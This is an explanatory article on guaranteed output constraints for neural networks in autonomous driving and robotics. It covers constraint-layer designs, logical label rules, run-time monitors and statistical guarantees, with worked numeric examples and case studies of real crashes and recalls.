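# Guaranteed output constraints in safety-critical perception and control for self-driving cars and robots

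## What is a guaranteed output constraint, and where in a driving or robot system can it sit?

A guaranteed output constraint, or hard constraint, is a limit that the output of a neural network satisfies for every input, whatever the network has learned. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which are set during training so that the function reproduces a body of examples or earns a high score in simulation. Self-driving cars and robots use such networks to recognise objects, predict where those objects will go, and choose steering and braking commands. Because the network learns its behaviour from data, nobody can tell from the weights what it will do with an image unlike those in its training set. With an output constraint, engineers can state in advance that, for example, the commanded acceleration will never exceed a given value or the predicted path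 will never bend more sharply than a car can steer.

### The processing chain

*Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* (Brosowsky, doctoral thesis, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2023) describes a driving system as a chain that senses, plans and acts. In more detail, sensors feed perception software, a localisation module works out where the vehicle is, and sensor fusion merges the results into one model of the surroundings. Prediction, planning and control follow. The table shows a simplified version of that chain for one car on a city street, with illustrative values. The ego vehicle is the car that the system drives.

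| Stage | What it does, with one output | An impossible or dangerous value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) measure the surroundings: a radar echo from 42 m away | A distance of −3 m |
| Detection | Finds objects in the raw data and labels them: a traffic light, red | A light that is red and green at once |
| Tracking | Links detections over time into objects with a position, speed and heading: the car ahead, at 14 m/s | A car that moves 5 m sideways in a tenth of a second |
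| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go: the car's path over the next 6 s | A turn tighter than its front wheels allow |
| Planning | Chooses the ego vehicle's own path: a lane change to the left | A path that runs through a parked van |
| Control | Turns the path into commands: accelerate at 1.5 m/s² | An acceleration after which the car can no longer stop in time |

A robot arm or a walking robot runs through much the same stages with other quantities, such as joint torques in the last row. A limit can sit at any stage, and a fault at one stage passes to the next. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update had interrupted communication between two on-board chips. Tesla told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) that the video networks then ran less consistently and could produce "negative object velocity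 detections", which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. A simple range limit on velocity would probably have missed the fault, because oncoming traffic also has a negative velocity in the usual sign convention.

Some systems replace the stages with one network that turns sensor data directly into commands. Brosowsky wrote in 2023 that the staged design is typical because people find it hard to trust an end-to-end network they cannot interpret. In an end-to-end network, a limit can act only at the stage in the last row of the table.

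### The definition

Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, a conference paper of 2021, wrote the guarantee as a formula:

$$\forall \theta \in \Theta,\ \forall s \in S,\ \forall x \in X:\quad f_\theta(x, s) \in C(s)$$

Here *x* is the input, *θ* is the set of learned weights, *s* is the numbers that describe the limit, and *C(s)* is the permitted set, which contains the outputs that the limit allows. Their main driving example is a controller that follows the car ahead. Its input *x* holds the distance to that car, the relative speed and acceleration, and the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration. The limit *s* consists of a minimum and a maximum acceleration, and *C(s)* is the interval between them.

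"For all *θ*" is the unusual condition. It means the limit holds whatever the network's weights are, even if they are random or were learned from corrupted data. "For all *x*" includes inputs that nobody planned for, such as images from a lens covered in mud. "For all *s*" lets the limit change from one moment to the next. The definition doesn't require the output to be correct, so a controller that always commands the midpoint of its interval satisfies it but would drive very badly.

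Designers usually guarantee an output constraint by ending the network with a constraint layer, which has no learned weights and maps any raw output into the permitted set.

### Penalties during training

An older way to make a network respect a rule is to punish violations while it trains. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the examples. A soft constraint adds a term that grows whenever an output breaks the rule:

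total loss = data loss + λ × rule loss

The factor λ sets how much the rule counts. Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, tried this in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator. They recorded a simple controller on ten tracks without other traffic and trained a network to predict its steering from camera images and sensor readings. Their rule was that once the car is three quarters of the way from the centre to an edge of the road, the steering must point back towards the middle. They added up the size of all violations into a "danger" score. On the more regular of their two data sets, raising λ at first lowered both the steering error and the danger score, but raising it too far made training worse.

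The same paper also measures the effect of a penalty in a separate toy task. The task has ten positions on a two-lane road with an obstacle in the left lane, and a small network chooses between left, right and straight on. The training data deliberately included mistakes, with the recorded car taking the best action 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. A network trained on this data alone assigned a probability of about 0.1 to turning left into the kerb from the starting position in the left lane. With the penalty at λ = 1, the probability fell to 0.0093.

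That is a tenfold improvement, but it still means almost one turn into the kerb per hundred attempts if the car picks its actions with those probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the method as making the model satisfy the constraints. A larger λ would lower the probability further, as they point out, but no λ can bring it to zero, because the network ends in a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero. Their own simulator runs had also shown that too large a λ does harm. A hard constraint is almost trivial to implement here, by removing "left" from the list of options whenever the car is in the left lane.

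According to *DiffSlack* (2026), the effect of a penalty depends on the penalty weights, the quality of the optimisation and the coverage of the training data. Coverage is a particular problem for cars, because the situations in which the limit matters may well be missing from the data.

Penalties are still useful. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) surveys safe variants of reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward. It recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft limits for preferences or for violations the system can recover from, such as driving slightly too fast. Hard limits require an accurate model of the vehicle and at least one permitted command, and they tend to produce cautious behavior. The survey advises training with penalties and applying a hard filter to the commands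 in operation.

### Consistency, physics and safety

Limits differ in what they rule out. Consistency limits exclude outputs that contradict themselves. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) sets out 243 such rules for the labels in a set of road videos, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. It tested six leading networks of the time, trained only on the labelled videos. More than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule, so networks evidently do not learn even obvious rules from examples. *ROAD-R* leaves out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians sometimes don't. Every hard limit needs the same care, because a network cannot report a real event that its permitted outputs exclude.

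A car's physical limits prevent it from jumping sideways or turning on the spot. Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, found that 26% of the paths an unconstrained network predicted for other vehicles were impossible to drive. To prevent this, they capped acceleration at 8 m/s² and steering at 45 degrees, roughly what a midsize saloon can do. When choosing such numbers, it is easy to describe how people usually drive instead of what a car can do. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests computer-generated traffic against a tyre-grip limit of 0.8 g (about 7.8 m/s²) on dry asphalt, and also against a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², which marks comfortable motorway driving. Drivers in the recorded data exceed the comfort value. It is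 harmless as a measure, but a network that had to stay below it could never predict another driver's emergency swerve.

A safety limit concerns what an output leads to. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 5 m/s², and carries out its next acceleration command *a* for half a second before the brakes take hold. The distance it needs to come to rest, in metres, is

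$$10 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a \cdot 0.5^2 + \frac{(10 + 0.5\,a)^2}{2 \cdot 5}$$

With 20 m of free road, the car can accelerate at up to about 4.1 m/s² and still stop in time. With 16 m the limit drops to 0.9 m/s², and with 15 m it is zero. An acceleration of 2 m/s² is physically ordinary in all three cases, but it is safe only with 20 m of free road.

The traffic-light rule is the same for every image, so engineers can review it once, offline. The stopping limit is different because the system has to compute it from each new measurement, which is why the definition includes the extra input *s*. Brosowsky and colleagues compute this limit for their following controller using a projection of how the car ahead will move, a response time, and bounds on how hard and how abruptly the ego vehicle may brake. They report that a collision can still occur, rarely, when another car cuts in closely.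 The command then stays inside its interval, but the interval no longer fits the situation on the road.

The same paper mentions human experts, map data, rule-based models and a second neural network as possible sources of the numbers in *s*. If a second network supplies them, the first network's guarantee depends on an output that may have no guarantee.

### Four routes to assurance

Engineers can gain assurance by building a limit into the network, proving a property after training, checking outputs while the vehicle is moving, or bounding how often errors occur.

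A built-in limit holds for every input and every set of weights, but it guarantees only the property that the permitted set expresses. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves this for limits written as linear inequalities on the output, and these inequalities may change with the input. Curved limits are harder, and *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles them by correcting the output in repeated small steps until it meets the limit to a chosen tolerance. Its guarantee depends on certain regularity conditions.

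Verification proves that a network with fixed weights has a property for every input in a stated region, for example that no slight change to a given image alters the label. It can prove relations between input and output that a set of permitted outputs cannot express. If engineers retrain the network, they have to prove the property again.

A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks outputs during operation and triggers a fallback if they fail. It covers the inputs the system actually receives, provided the check is sound and the fallback happens in time. Its great advantage is that it can use independent evidence. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes the position, size and heading that a network predicts for a vehicle, computes the radar echo such a vehicle should produce, and compares it with the echo the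 radar received. A mismatch can reveal that a prediction is wrong even if it violates no limit.

A monitor that replaces every forbidden command with a permitted one protects the command exactly as well as a built-in constraint layer does. The two approaches differ in training, and Zhao and colleagues warn that corrections added afterwards may lead to poorer solutions than training with the constraint in place.

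Statistical guarantees bound a rate. One form, which *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its work on humanoid and flying robots, requires the robot to stay within a safe region for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.01, one run in a hundred may leave it. Another form, conformal prediction, uses held-out data to widen predictions until they contain the truth at a chosen rate. Statistical guarantees can cover whether an output is correct, which a limit on the output alone cannot. But they average over situations like those in the data, so they don't guarantee anything about the particular junction ahead. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) treats the hard constraint as the special case in which the probability equals one, which no finite number of test runs can establish.

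### In range and wrong

In March 2018 a test vehicle of Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, which were all valid labels but not correct ones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and while it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. The crosswalk restriction was in effect the rule that Giunchiglia and colleagues later declined to write, and it excluded the correct label. The NTSB also criticised the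 distracted operator and the company's safety culture.

A numeric estimate can also satisfy its constraint and still be wrong. If a constraint layer keeps a distance estimate between 0 and 200 m, the network can still output 165 m for an obstacle 15 m away, an error of 150 m. With that estimate, the stopping formula above gives a maximum permitted acceleration of about 58 m/s², when it should be zero. No road car can accelerate that hard, so the limit no longer rules out any acceleration the car can achieve.

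## How can a network be built so that its output cannot leave the permitted set?

In every construction, the last learned layer produces a raw output, which is a set of numbers that can take any value, and a constraint layer turns these numbers into a permitted output. *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2023) distinguishes two strategies. A projection keeps a raw output that is already permitted and moves any other to the boundary of the permitted set. A parametrisation uses the raw numbers as coordinates that always map to a point inside the set.

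### One number in an interval

Suppose the network outputs an acceleration, and the permitted set is the interval from −3.5 to 1.0 m/s². The simplest projection is clipping, which replaces anything above 1.0 by 1.0 and anything below −3.5 by −3.5. The simplest parametrisation uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The layer then stretches the result over the interval:

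$$a = a_{min} + (a_{max} - a_{min})\,\sigma(z)$$

A raw value of 0 gives −1.25 m/s², the middle of the interval. A raw value of 1 gives −0.21, and 10 gives 0.9998.

Clipping and the sigmoid affect training differently. Training computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and uses it to adjust the weights. Suppose the raw output is 1.7 and the correct answer is 0.5. The clipped output is 1.0 and would still be 1.0 if the raw output fell to 1.6, so the gradient is zero and the example does not change the weights. The sigmoid's gradient is never zero, although at z = 10 it is about 5,500 times smaller than at z = 0. Both methods take almost no computing time, and both extend to several outputs if each output has its own interval.

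Ordinary networks already contain hard constraints of this sort. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) mentions the sigmoid and the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one.

### Weighted corners

ConstraintNet, the architecture for which Brosowsky and colleagues wrote down the guarantee, uses the softmax to handle more than intervals. Its permitted sets are convex polytopes, which are regions with flat sides and no dents, such as triangles and boxes. Every point in such a region is a weighted average of the corners, so the network produces one raw number per corner and the constraint layer computes

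$$\varphi(z, s) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(s), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here *v_i(s)* are the corners, which are determined by the numbers *s* that describe the limit. The corners of an interval are its two ends. For the interval from −3.5 to 1.0 m/s² and raw values (0, 1), the weights are 0.269 and 0.731, and the output is 0.269 × (−3.5) + 0.731 × 1.0 = −0.21 m/s². The sigmoid gave the same value for z = 1, because the two formulas coincide when there are two corners.

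The learned layers also need the limit as an input. If the upper limit drops from 1.0 to 0 while the raw values stay at (0, 1), the command falls from −0.21 to −0.94 m/s², although −0.21 would still be permitted. ConstraintNet therefore passes *s* to the learned layers so that they can adjust the raw values to it. During training, Brosowsky and colleagues draw a random limit for each example, always one that permits the correct answer. The same image is paired with many limits, and the network learns to give the same answer under all of them.

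Averaging is guaranteed to keep the output in the permitted region only if the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, a car can pass a parked van on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths runs into the van. For a non-convex region, Brosowsky and colleagues suggest dividing it into triangles, predicting one point in each, and choosing among the triangles with another softmax.

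Konstantinov and Utkin raise a more serious problem, the number of corners. When ten outputs have separate intervals, the layer needs only two corners per output. But if a single limit applies to all ten jointly, the layer needs the corners of a ten-dimensional shape, and even a box in ten dimensions has 1,024.

### An early test on faces

Brosowsky and colleagues tested the design on CelebA, a set of photographs of single faces. They modified ResNet50, a standard image network, to locate the nose and both eyes. They fed in the limit at the 22nd layer, roughly halfway through, reasoning that early layers recognise only simple features such as edges. The basic limit confined all three points to a box around the face, which in practice a face detector might supply. A stricter version also required the left eye to be to the left of the right eye, and both eyes to be above the nose. This rule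 also fits the corner method, because if both horizontal eye positions lie between *l* and *u* and in the right order, the pair lies in a triangle with corners (*l*, *l*), (*l*, *u*) and (*u*, *u*).

The table gives the mean squared error and the prediction time for the whole test set, averaged over 30 runs. The triangle test concerned only the nose.

| Limit | ConstraintNet | Projection | No limit |
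|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 11.23; 33.2 s | 11.99; 64.8 s | 17.42; 32.9 s |
| Box and order of eyes and nose | 9.70; 33.7 s | 10.44; 67.5 s | 17.42; 32.9 s |
| Triangle (nose only) | 3.03; 34.2 s | 3.30; 295.5 s | 8.02; 32.9 s |

The comparison with the unconstrained network is unfair. Brosowsky and colleagues applied the same kind of randomly generated limits to the test images as in training, so these limits evidently also contained the correct answer. A box that is sure to contain the nose gives a lot of information about where the nose is, and the unconstrained network didn't have that information. Brosowsky and colleagues acknowledge that both constrained networks use the information in the limit. The drop from 17.42 to 11.23 therefore doesn't show that a constraint layer makes a network more accurate.

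ConstraintNet did slightly better than projection given the same limits. With plain boxes, ConstraintNet's whole lead comes from one of the six coordinates, the horizontal position of the right eye. On the other five together, projection did slightly better (9.06 against 9.17). With the order rule added, ConstraintNet leads on five of the six.

I would put little weight on the runtimes for boxes.

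Projecting onto a box only requires clipping each coordinate, which takes almost no time, but Brosowsky and colleagues ran a general-purpose optimisation layer for every shape, including boxes.

### Projection onto several limits

For a general convex set, projection means solving a small optimisation problem for every input. If ŷ is the raw output, the layer returns

$$P(\hat y) = \arg\min_{y \in C(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2$$

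With a single linear limit, a·y ≤ b, the solution is a formula:

$$P(\hat y) = \hat y - \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; a \cdot \hat y - b)$$

Suppose two motors share a power supply, so their outputs must satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. The raw output (2, 1.5) exceeds this limit by 1.5, so the formula subtracts half of that from each number and gives (1.25, 0.75). With several limits at once, there is no such formula in general, and a solver has to find the nearest permitted point, both in training and in use.

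Projection has the same weakness in training as clipping. The raw output (3, 2.5) also leads to (1.25, 0.75). If the best answer were (0.5, 0.5), lowering both raw numbers by the same small amount would not change the result, so the gradient can't move the output towards the interior. Schneider and Kuhn (2026) call this gradient saturation in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*. They trained networks to distribute a fleet of ride-sharing cars over 150 city zones with a cap per zone. The network with a projection layer served 72% of demand, while networks using any of four other constraint layers served 84%. They attribute the gap to the lost gradients, which is consistent with the results, but the test doesn't isolate that cause.

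### A correction without a solver

Min and Azizan found a formula that handles several linear limits at once. They write the limits as l ≤ Ay ≤ u, with one row of the matrix *A* per limit, and compute

$$y = \hat y + A^{+}\big[\max(0,\, l - A\hat y) - \max(0,\, A\hat y - u)\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}$$

The bracket contains the amount by which the raw output breaks each limit. Multiplying by A⁺ turns these amounts into a correction that moves every out-of-range constrained quantity exactly to its bound and leaves the other constrained quantities unchanged. *A*, *l* and *u* may all depend on the input.

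HardNet's result is permitted but not always the nearest permitted point. Even a limit that the raw output already satisfies can change the command. If the two-motor example also has the limit y₂ ≤ 2, the raw output (2, 1.5) already satisfies it, so projection still gives (1.25, 0.75). HardNet has to keep y₂ at 1.5, so it corrects only the other motor and gives (0.5, 1.5).

In a test with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, HardNet came within about 1% of a conventional optimiser's result and took 6.7 ms for the test set, compared with the optimiser's 1,182 ms. Its formula requires the rows of *A* to be linearly independent, so there can be no more two-sided limits than outputs. For example, if a network outputs steering and acceleration and each has its own interval, the formula cannot also limit how hard the car may brake while turning.

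CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, removes the cap. For each combination of limits it tries, it computes a point where those limits hold with equality. It then discards the points that break any other limit and selects the remaining point nearest to the raw output. A second learned output can move each point along the boundary, so the network can learn which permitted point best serves the task.

CAffNet can be slow, because the number of combinations can nearly double with every added limit. In a test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, HardNet took 1.8 ms for 1,000 problems but violated almost every equation, by 0.014 at most. CAffNet violated none and took 1,298 ms. A reduced version that skips many combinations took 714 ms. Zhao and colleagues warn that the command may jump when two candidate points are equally near, which matters for steering.

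Both papers report gains in accuracy. Min and Azizan trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested between −2 and 2. HardNet's squared error was 0.16, against 1.85 for a plain network, but outside the training range the limits were the only information available. In a similar test, Zhao and colleagues drew their training points from the whole range. They report an error 73% lower than that of a penalty-trained network (0.0012 against 0.0045), but the penalty-trained network's error had a standard deviation of 0.0057 over five runs.

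An experiment with a simulated robot gives stronger evidence for including the layer during training. When the robot's network was trained without the layer and the layer was added afterwards, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

### Shrinking along a ray

Another family of methods starts from a fixed point well inside the permitted set and treats the raw output as a step away from it. If the step would cross the boundary, the layer shortens it. *RAYEN*, by Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, does this with

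$$y = y_0 + \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa},\, \lVert v \rVert\right)\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where *y₀* is the interior point, *v* the step and 1/κ the distance to the boundary in that direction. For the motors, with the interior point at (0, 0), the step (2, 1.5) crosses the line y₁ + y₂ = 2 after 57% of its length, and the output is (1.14, 0.86).

Finding where a ray meets a boundary is much easier than finding the nearest point on it, and the ray method also works for curved convex sets. Tordesillas and colleagues cover linear and quadratic limits, cones, and conditions on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Imposing 1,000 quadratic limits on 1,000 outputs added 8 ms. They compute the interior point in advance for one permitted set. This is a drawback for driving, because a stopping limit that changes with every measurement would need a new interior point each time. Finding one is trivial for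 an interval, where the midpoint works, but not for a complicated set.

Konstantinov and Utkin use the same geometry, but their network outputs a separate number that sets how far to go along the ray. A sigmoid turns this number into a fraction of the distance to the boundary, so the output can lie anywhere along the ray before the boundary. They also allow limits that depend on the input.

RAYEN shares part of projection's training problem, since all raw outputs beyond the boundary on the same ray end at the same point. Schneider and Kuhn avoid this by shrinking every step:

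$$p(u) = u_0 + r(\lVert u - u_0 \rVert^2)\,(q(u) - u_0)$$

Here *u* is the raw output, *u₀* the interior point, *q(u)* the point where RAYEN would stop, and *r* a factor that approaches 1 with distance but never reaches it. One choice is r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ). With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the raw output (2, 1.5) becomes (1.00, 0.75) and (4, 3) becomes (1.10, 0.83), whereas RAYEN would return (1.14, 0.86) for both. Some gradient therefore remains outside the set, though it shrinks with distance, as the sigmoid's does.

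The method also changes raw outputs that are already permitted. With the same settings it turns (1, 0.5) into (0.6, 0.3), so engineers cannot add it to a network that they have already trained. In a test on investment portfolios it reached a return-to-risk ratio of 0.70, against 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for projection, and inference took 0.76 ms, against 5.81 ms for projection. In the ride-sharing test it did no better than RAYEN. The evidence that preserving gradients in this way helps therefore comes from one financial task, and it may not carry over to vehicles.

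### Curved limits and tolerances

Some limits leave a permitted set with a hole in it, for example "stay outside the obstacle". HardNet++, by Goertzen and colleagues, approximates each curved limit by a straight one at the current point, applies a correction, and repeats:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y - J^{\top} M^{-1} r, \qquad M = J J^{\top} + \varepsilon I$$

Here *y* is the current point, *J* contains the slopes of the limits at *y*, and *r* contains the amounts by which *y* breaks them. The term εI damps the step. Without it, the correction would have to run parallel to every limit that *y* already satisfies, as in HardNet, and could stall before reaching the permitted set when the limits are curved.

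The steps are easiest to see with a circular limit, although a ray method would enforce that limit exactly. For y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1, ε = 0.3 and a start at (2, 0), the first coordinate goes to 1.264, then 1.038, 1.003 and 1.0002. The violation shrinks quickly but doesn't reach zero.

Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that plans ten steps ahead around an obstacle. The task had 50 outputs and 80 limits. After 500 corrections, the largest violation over 100 starting positions was 0.006 for the obstacle limit and 0.058 for the equations of motion. For a network trained with a penalty, the largest violations were 0.045 and 0.209.

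HardNet++ also proves that, under certain conditions, the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. One condition is that ε exceeds half of *L*, a constant that measures how sharply the squared violation curves. The equations of motion in the paper's test make *L* at least 2, so the proof would need ε above 1, but the test used 0.3. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the small violations measured in the test. HardNet++ doesn't strictly provide a guaranteed output constraint, because the output can lie slightly outside *C(s)*. Engineers can compensate by setting the limit tighter than necessary, but only if they have a reliable bound on the remaining violation.

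### Choosing a construction

| Construction | Permitted sets | Can the set change with each input? | Main computing cost | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled sigmoid | Intervals | Yes | Negligible | Approached |
| ConstraintNet | Convex polytopes, sectors of a circle | Yes | Number of corners | Approached |
| Projection | Any convex set | Yes | A solver run per input | Reached |
| HardNet | Linear limits, no more than outputs | Yes | One small matrix inversion | Reached |
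| CAffNet | Any number of linear limits | Yes | Number of combinations | Reached |
| RAYEN | Linear and many curved convex limits | No | One ray per input | Reached |
| Soft-Radial Projection | Any convex set with an interior | Yes, at extra cost | One ray per input | Approached |
| HardNet++ | Smooth curved limits, including holes | Yes | Hundreds of corrections | Met to a tolerance |

The scaled sigmoid or a clip is enough to bound a single acceleration. The more elaborate methods become useful when a limit involves several outputs at once.

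A constraint layer could in principle reduce the range of functions a network can approximate. A family of networks is called a universal approximator if, given enough neurons, it can come as close as desired to any function of a broad class. Min and Azizan, Zhao and colleagues, and Schneider and Kuhn each prove a version of this for their layers, showing that the constrained network can approximate any function that respects the limits. Projection preserves this ability because moving a point to the nearest permitted point never takes it further from a permitted target, so a raw output that is close to the target stays close. HardNet's correction can increase the distance, but only by a bounded factor.

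These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may still fail to find them. Projection has the property, yet it performed worst in the ride-sharing test.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sigmoid formula returns exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17, and rounding in the next step can put the output above the limit in its last digit. An excess of a ten-millionth of a metre per second squared doesn't matter to a car, but it could cause a run-time monitor that tests for a ≤ a_max to trigger a fallback. For an interval, a final clip prevents this because it compares numbers without calculating new ones. For other linear limits, a small safety margin works.

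An empty permitted set is more dangerous. Suppose a car must brake at 5 m/s² or harder to stop in time, while another rule forbids braking harder than 3.5 m/s². The upper limit on acceleration is then −5 and the lower limit −3.5, and no number satisfies both. The sigmoid formula still produces an output without an error message. For z = 0 it gives −4.25 m/s², which exceeds the braking limit and still doesn't stop the car in time. Clipping returns −5 or −3.5, depending on which bound the program applies last. A solver at least reports that no solution exists, and CAffNet has no candidate to choose from. Tordesillas and colleagues check in advance that an interior point exists, which works because their set is fixed. If the limits change over time, the system has to compare them before the constraint layer runs, and the engineers have to decide beforehand which limit to relax.

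## What limits can be imposed on detections and labels?

An object detector outputs the position and size of a box around each object, and a score between 0 and 1 for every label the box could have. Software then assigns the labels whose scores exceed a threshold, often 0.5. Intervals and inequalities like those in the previous section can limit the box's position and size. Logical rules can limit its labels to a finite list of permitted combinations.

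### The rules in ROAD-R

ROAD-R covers 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car in Oxford. Its 41 labels are for 10 types of agent (such as pedestrian, bus and traffic light), 19 actions and 12 locations. Traffic light colours count as actions.

Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote each of the 243 requirements as a list of conditions joined by "or", at least one of which must hold. The traffic-light requirement is "not red, or not green", and 214 requirements forbid a pair of labels in this way. Another 27 state what a label requires. For example, "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist" becomes "not crossing, or pedestrian, or cyclist". Of the last two, one requires every box to have at least one agent label, and the other requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of 41 labels, the requirements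 permit 4,985,868, or about one in 440,000.

People wrote the rules, dropped any that followed from the others, and kept only those that all the human annotations satisfied. This last check removed at least one sensible rule, "An agent cannot move towards and away from the car at once", because some of the annotations were wrong. The check also can't detect a rule that holds in these 22 videos but fails elsewhere.

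### Compliance and accuracy

The six detectors' share of rule-breaking predictions, above 90% throughout, was lowest at a threshold of 0.1 and reached 99% at 0.9.

These figures overstate how often the detectors contradict themselves. Raising the threshold only removes labels, so it cannot create a forbidden pair. The rise towards 99% must therefore come from missing labels, such as a box with no agent. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, and most of the predictions broke about two. But all six detectors did sometimes contradict themselves by labelling a light both red and green.

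As remedies, Giunchiglia and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the training loss, correcting the outputs afterwards, and doing both. The table shows the results for one of the six networks, RCGRU. Accuracy is the mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds the instances of each label without false alarms. A detection counts only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

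| Method | Accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the rules | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| Best penalty in training | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Correction with the fewest label changes | 30.56 | None |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 30.78 | None |
| Best penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | None |

The penalty improved accuracy but left compliance almost unchanged, possibly in part because of how it turns a rule into a number. The version that worked best for RCGRU, called Łukasiewicz, adds up the scores of a rule's conditions and treats a total of 1 or more as full satisfaction. If red scores 0.7 and green 0.6, the rule "not red, or not green" gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the penalty is the remaining 0.3. But if ten agent labels score 0.1 each, a rule that requires at least one of them gets a total of 1 and no penalty, although no label comes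 near a threshold of 0.5.

The gain in accuracy also depends on the penalty. The Gödel penalty lowered RCGRU's accuracy to 29.57, and the Łukasiewicz penalty slightly lowered the accuracy of a different network.

Correcting the outputs guaranteed that they met the constraints but barely affected accuracy. Making the fewest possible changes lowered accuracy for all six networks. The weighted correction never lowered it, but the largest gain was 0.18 points. For each network, the paper reports the best result from nine thresholds, and that selection alone could explain gains of this size.

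### Repairing one traffic light

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores a traffic light 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green. It assigns both labels, which the rule forbids. Removing either label satisfies the rule, so counting changes alone gives no basis for choosing between the colours.

The weighted method gives each removal a penalty equal to the detector's average precision for that label multiplied by the label's score. If the average precision is 0.5 for both colours, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for removing red and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for removing green. Removing green has the lowest penalty, so the output becomes "red". A solver finds repairs that satisfy all 243 rules together in at most a few milliseconds.

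If the light is green, the repaired output is consistent but false. The original output at least included the correct colour, and its contradiction showed that something was wrong. After the repair, a planner receives a red-light label with no sign of the error.

In this case the car stops unnecessarily. The opposite error is more dangerous, but the cost formula doesn't account for danger. If the detector's average precision were 0.4 for red and 0.6 for green, removing red would cost 0.28 and removing green 0.36. The output would be "green" even though red had the higher score. Designers could assign a higher cost to removing red. They could also remove both colours, which satisfies the rule too, and have the planner treat a light of unknown colour as red. The lowest-cost repair never removes both, because removing two labels always costs more than removing one.

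The guarantee also applies only at the threshold used for the repair. Giunchiglia and colleagues move each score they change just past the threshold, so a green score of 0.6 drops to 0.499. A later component that uses a threshold of 0.4 would again label the light both red and green.

### From a rule to a layer

A solver that runs after the network does not affect the network's training. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) presents a constraint layer that trains with the rest of the network. The layer accepts only rules with at least one positive label, so it cannot express "not red, or not green" or any of ROAD-R's other 213 forbidden pairs. In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues extended the approach to all rules of this logical form, including those with no positive labels.

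CCN+ fixes the labels one at a time in a chosen order. Each rule limits the last of its labels in that order, given the scores of the earlier ones. If red comes before green, red keeps its 0.7 and the layer computes

$$\text{green}' = \min(\text{green},\; 1 - \text{red}) = \min(0.6,\; 0.3) = 0.3$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the light is labeled red. If green comes first in the order, green keeps its score of 0.6, red drops to 0.4, and the same light is labeled green. Training with the layer in place lets the network adapt to the order, but the order can still determine the label in doubtful cases.

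The layer also has to avoid setting scores that leave no valid score for a later label. Take the rules "a red signal belongs to a traffic light" and "a car is not a traffic light". Suppose the layer has already fixed car at 0.8 and red at 0.7. The first rule then requires a score of at least 0.7 for traffic light, and the second allows at most 0.2. To prevent this, the software works out in advance what the rules imply together, in this case that a car cannot show a red signal. The layer then lowers red to 0.2 before it sets the score for traffic light, so a traffic light score of 0.2 satisfies both rules.

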